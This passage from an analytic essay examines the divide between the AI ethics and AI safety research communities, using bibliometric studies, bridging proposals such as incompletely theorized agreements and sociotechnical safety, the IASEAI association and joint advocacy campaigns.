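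Tegmark's remark is trivially true, since human extinction would also end wrongful arrests. But if that were a reason to neglect wrongful arrests now, it would also be a reason to neglect cancer and every war short of a nuclear one. A person wrongly jailed tonight is harmed whatever happens to humanity later. How much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can prevent it, and the remark addresses neither.

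Ranking one harm below another doesn't by itself silence anyone. A nurse who treats a heart attack before a broken wrist isn't calling the second patient a liar. Neither Hinton nor Tegmark asked anyone to stop talking about bias, and Tegmark shared the programme with Tawana Petty, who campaigns against biased AI. So Häggström's asymmetry holds for these two remarks. But the patient with the broken wrist has a real complaint if the nurse never calls her, or if only people with heart trouble wrote the rules for the queue. Critics could also say that the side with more press coverage has less need to tell the other to be quiet. People on both sides have also belittled the other's concerns, and Bristow and colleagues record that some in AI safety have dismissed concerns about algorithmic harm as politically one-sided "pet issues".

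### Who speaks for affected groups

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. One reply is that prominent AI ethics researchers aren't the people AI harms most either. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò made a general version of this argument in his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He argued that people who want to "listen to the most affected" usually end up deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. But schools, employers and borders have already affected who gets into the room, so deference can give more authority to relatively fortunate people while everyone outside stays unheard. He gave the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents whose water was contaminated with lead needed safe water more than they needed others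 to honour their perspective.

Researchers can be far removed from the people affected by AI. Some of the Kenyan workers who screened violent and abusive material to help train ChatGPT took home as little as $1.32 an hour. In Los Angeles, a scoring system for homeless people repeatedly rated an older Black woman, known by the pseudonym Mellow, as ineligible for housing. Her appeals failed until she cornered a city official at a public event, who approved a review. A professor could not have won her that review with a newspaper column about algorithmic bias, but might have with an audit of the scoring system.

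Critics can accept all of this. Gebru's authority on face recognition comes from measured error rates, which would be equally good evidence if anyone else had reported them. Táíwò's argument is at least as awkward for people who claim to speak for humanity, since almost all of humanity is absent from the discussion.

Chowdhury's description of the campaigners also leaves open what affected groups themselves think about extinction. The concern extends beyond the West. At an event hosted by Sanders and transcribed by Pekingnology, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi indicated that he shared it. But as a leading scientist, he is no more typical of affected groups than Hinton is. To show how widely the fear is shared, pollsters would have to ask the same question of women and men, different racial groups and people in different countries. Even if respondents agreed that extinction is a danger, we would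 not know whether they thought it more urgent than paying their rent.

### Race in 69,290 research papers

The critics' best recent evidence is a study that Silva and Oduro published in November 2026. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of 69,290 papers, 2,182 were mainly about safety. Only eight of those mentioned race, six of them incidentally, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Eleven per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

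Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers over the period and overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and its yearly output rose from 318 papers to 1,213. These figures are poor evidence that safety crowded out ethics across the field, though by 2025 ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent at the mainstream technical conferences.

Some of the gap on race follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one class. They defined ethics partly by harms such as discrimination, and safety by dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper showing that a chatbot's safety training makes it treat speakers of African American English unfairly would normally count as ethics, because they put papers on social bias in language models there unless the papers treated it mainly as a safety problem for the most capable systems. The remaining safety papers therefore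 contain little about race partly because most papers on social bias were classed as ethics.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class label. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because the sorting had already removed most papers on discrimination. Another is whether abstracts describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics, and only 3 of 254 race-focused papers used any safety vocabulary. This second measure is more informative, but it counts "bias" and "fairness" as ethics vocabulary when they are also the ordinary words for the subject.

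Publication venue is the most independent of the three measures. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 per cent of all the papers but 55 per cent of the race-focused ones, while the four machine-learning conferences published over three-quarters of all the papers but only 30 per cent of the race-focused ones. Researchers on race may prefer conferences where reviewers know their subject, or reviewers elsewhere may turn them away. The figures fit both explanations, but either way most machine-learning researchers will rarely encounter this work at their own conferences.

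The study is also weaker evidence about warnings of extinction than its totals suggest. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and industry reports, yet researchers worried about existential risk have built much of their intellectual ecosystem outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. The record of AI ethics is also weak. Only 77 of its 4,226 papers, under 2 per cent, named Black or African-diaspora communities in their abstracts, although Silva and Oduro treat this as a minimum. Over half of the race-focused papers referred only to unspecified minorities.

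Two findings hold up fairly well against these objections. First, none of the 91 safety papers on testing models for harm and trustworthiness made race a substantial topic, although that category explicitly included biased and unfair outputs. Second, other researchers, who published their work as ethics, found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harm racialised users. People who build safety measures have good reason to check for such harm, whatever they think about extinction.

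The other finding comes from company policy and doesn't depend on how anyone sorted the papers. Leading AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that will trigger extra safeguards. These focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most include no trigger for racial discrimination, however severe. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Companies may address discrimination under other policies, and the law may require them to. But Hinton said bias needs to be confronted urgently, and most of these frameworks don't require companies to do that.

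## Attempts to join the two communities

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety rarely write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

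The gap is real but probably less clean than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by counting keywords, and just over half of the authors in this network had work that matched both lists. They also argue that a few people connect the two sides. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities to 5 per cent of papers, but the figure in their results is for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes from one side to the other. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people would therefore lie on most of the shortest routes between almost any two groups in this network, so the finding is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

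Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to measure what researchers do with each other's ideas, which co-authorship can't show. Their study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection plus the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Each paper got two scores from one to four, one for engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and one for integration (how far it combines both fields' concerns). Counting scores of three or more as high gives four modes, shown here for the 3,536 papers with full text available.

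| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A confrontational paper might argue that worry about future extinction hides the harm AI does now. A coexisting paper covers both concerns without discussing how they interact. A bridging paper describes where the fields disagree and looks for work they could still do together.

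Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were about twice as likely to take a coexisting or bridging approach. This fits Häggström's impression that most of the hostility comes from AI ethics, but the count is 26 papers against six. It also leaves out social media and the forums where people in AI safety do much of their arguing, so it could easily miss their more hostile remarks.

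The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Luna. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of its decisions, and their initial agreement with it was modest (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons convinced them. The higher figures are therefore a poor test of whether the model was right. They checked only 100 of the disengaged papers, and if the model had misjudged just 1 per cent of all the papers in that group, about 34 would belong in the smaller modes.

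The word "disengagement" also makes the result sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but they also count any paper that never raises the subject. A statistician's paper on fair lending would count as disengaged if it didn't mention rogue AI, even though leaving the subject out isn't a refusal to discuss it.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

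Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way to cooperate without resolving the underlying argument. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people settle on a practical rule while still disagreeing about what justifies it. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when the deeper disagreement won't end soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

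One of their examples is AI that steers what people see and do. Suppose a bill required anyone using such a system to disclose it and admit outside auditors. A campaigner against workplace surveillance might support the bill because software already watches and pressures warehouse staff. Someone worried about existential risk might support it because a future government with far better tools could fix its own values in place permanently, a danger known as value lock-in. Neither has to persuade the other, because they only need to agree on the bill's text. Futerman's proposed coalition against the leading AI companies relies on the same idea.

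Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement like this can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. If legislators amended the bill to cover only the most powerful systems, the second supporter might be satisfied while the warehouse staff got nothing. They also warn that settling early on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something vague such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which a bank could sign while still giving women lower credit limits. They propose tying each agreement to a specific, workable policy.

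They also argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems continued to agree closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems, while a public feud in nanotechnology in 2003 left a caricature of the field. Three or four chosen cases can't establish a rule, but they make it plausible that feuding does harm.

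### Changing what safety researchers study

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson went beyond proposing an alliance and argued that the mainly technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They said that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. For example, in addition to testing whether a model refuses to help with fraud, researchers would examine who deploys it, who profits, and who can complain when it goes wrong.

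*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a workshop Lazar helped to organise at Stanford that November for researchers from both communities. There, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, used a result from AI safety to argue for inclusion. If a system maximises a score that leaves out some of the things its user cares about, then under certain assumptions it will eventually sacrifice those things to raise the score. The same reasoning applies if the single user is replaced by many people who each care about one thing. Anyone the designers leave out then ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. Some in the audience doubted that the mathematics would carry over to real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent of each other. Even so, the argument gives safety researchers a reason from within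 their own theory to consult affected groups.

Two companies had already used public input to write rules for AI systems. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people in the United States and turned their discussions into rules for a chatbot. The rules differed from those that developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. A model trained on those principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

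Members of the audience questioned how legitimate the focus groups were, because a leading developer ran them and its researchers wrote the final rules. The participants had some say over how a chatbot should answer, a much narrower power than deciding which risks matter or whether to release the chatbot. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, also calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much work on AI safety.

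The sociotechnical approach has attracted people from both sides. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* put Lazar and Nelson's article first on its reading list. In their joint *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), including Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, found significant overlap in what the different camps want from AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, however, think it remains unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from ordinary safety work.

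### Practical advice, and the case for starting with problems

Bristow and colleagues offer advice that individuals and institutions could follow immediately. A government can make different departments responsible for different harms, so that nobody has to choose one concern for the whole state. Researchers can test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the distraction hypothesis. People can also act as "surprising validators", admitting when the other side is right or their own side is wrong, as Narayanan did when he gave up that hypothesis. Bristow and colleagues also suggest working across disciplines and, where appropriate, giving the public a formal say through bodies such as citizens' assemblies.

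Some people who want to join the two communities accept that others reject the idea entirely or want something in return. Some in AI ethics would like AI safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. That seems an easy concession, since it doesn't require anyone to give up a belief about the risk.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh start with shared research problems and expect better relations between researchers to follow. They do so because they think joining the two communities may be impractical, given their different priorities and funders, and joining their worldviews may be undesirable, since researchers working independently can notice different things.

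Safeguards can interfere with each other. When a toxicity filter harms racialised users, as in the work Silva and Oduro pointed to, a remedy from one field has created a problem that the other field studies, and someone has to measure both effects at once. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that does this by requiring a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards while also treating groups fairly.

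Existing bridging papers seldom do such technical work and more often discuss values. About 31 per cent of them address moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with robustness against attack, a subject of 20 per cent of disengaged papers. Bridging papers also tend to mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but contribute fewer methods for reducing it, though both of these differences could be due to chance.

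### A joint association

The most ambitious attempt to join the two communities is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as an independent nonprofit that connects experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry. Its leaders come from both communities. Stuart Russell sits on the board, and doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford, a well-known scholar of AI's social harms, on the steering committee.

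The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. According to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), it ended with a ten-point call to action, which included binding safety standards and more public money for research. The second conference, in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* shows that the programme included a panel with the human rights group WITNESS and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which publishes an index of AI and democratic values.

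Getting these people to the same conference is an achievement, given how rarely they write together. The association also published Roytburg and Miller's study in its proceedings, including their complaint that its own call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. That separation would make the conference a case of compartmentalised coexistence.

Affected groups have a less obvious place in the association. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* says the first conference was free but by invitation only, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster. This is much harder for a content moderator in Nairobi than for a human rights lawyer. Civil society groups can speak for such workers, but the association's stated purpose is to connect experts.

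### Campaigns with unions, parents and churches

Joint campaigns predate the association. In 2021 Stix and Maas cited years of shared work on military AI by activists, lawyers and bodies such as the Future of Life Institute. As examples of broad collaboration, Bristow and colleagues list later open letters on non-consensual deepfakes, legal protection for independent testers of AI, and the inclusion of general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covers general-purpose AI, but that doesn't show that the letter caused its inclusion.

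A broader alliance formed in March 2026 around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against uncontrolled advanced AI, endorsed it. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Actors and teachers have their own livelihoods at stake, so the campaign involved affected groups more directly than an open letter from professors could. But an endorsement shows only that a union accepted the text, not that it helped decide what to demand.

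The same month, a protest called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the protesters were mostly men and nearly all white. The article argues that AI safety needs many more people and will find them by campaigning about jobs, children and surveillance.

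In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which themes people find most compelling in messages about AI risk. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, using eighteen short messages on six themes. Respondents answered fifteen questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children ranked second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

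The survey is useful evidence against leading a mass campaign with extinction, but it gives little support to AI ethics, because messages about inequality also did badly and none of the six themes was surveillance or wrongful arrest. A campaign that followed the results might talk about jobs and teenagers and leave out the woman with the unfair credit limit. The survey also measured which messages people preferred, and stating a preference is much easier than phoning a senator. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

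### Who sets the destination

Trippenbach and colleagues want public pressure for rules against AI's risks, including extinction, and they count themselves among those moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. Their advice to talk about jobs therefore invites the objection that bridging the two communities recruits affected groups, such as content moderators, to an agenda already set. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, comes close to confirming this in Transformer's article: "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

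Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives a better answer in the same article. He thinks job losses, surveillance and existential risk all come from unaccountable executives and investors who are concentrating power in their companies. He also wants campaigns to put the people most affected at their centre, because he thinks they will fight hardest. This strategy applies the shared-cause argument and has the same weakness, since some present harms don't come from those companies.

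The commentator Anton Leicht has the opposite worry. He expects that if AI safety becomes an "omnicause" that adopts everyone's concerns, the final bill will leave out existential risk. So people on both sides fear that a coalition will use their support and then abandon their cause. A bill that protected children from chatbots but ignored loss of control would test the alliance, as would a bill that did the reverse. If only one partner can walk away from such a bill, the alliance is closer to one side recruiting the other than to a bridge between them.

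Another objection is that a shared vocabulary lets people who have changed nothing appear to have changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can invoke each other's concerns without altering their own methods or priorities. Many critics applauded a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include harm to vulnerable people. But Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the speech still tied policy to "safe AI". Britain's AI Safety Institute gave some reason for his caution when it promised to study bias and later said it would not. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adds that the word "safety" can hide political choices. For example, limits on chip exports to China can pass as a safety measure even though rising tension with China might increase existential risk.

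The best protection here is to insist on specific policies, as Stix and Maas do, because anyone can check whether a promised audit took place. A government could still change its mind, but it would have a harder time hiding the change.

Bridging can also hide disagreements that ought to stay open. Many confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target for an AI system. A joint project that assumed this was possible would take a side in that dispute without addressing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede much of this. They say some disagreements can't and shouldn't be resolved, want clearer ways to separate factual disputes from conflicts over values, and allow that confrontation or separate work may sometimes do more good.

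Affected groups may disagree with both communities, and with one another. At the Stanford workshop, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that power shapes even what counts as a risk, and that affected communities need the chance to state their own goals for AI. She admitted that it was unclear whom to invite from countries that currently have little say. Participants also asked how to keep long consultations from delaying justice for the people they were meant to help.
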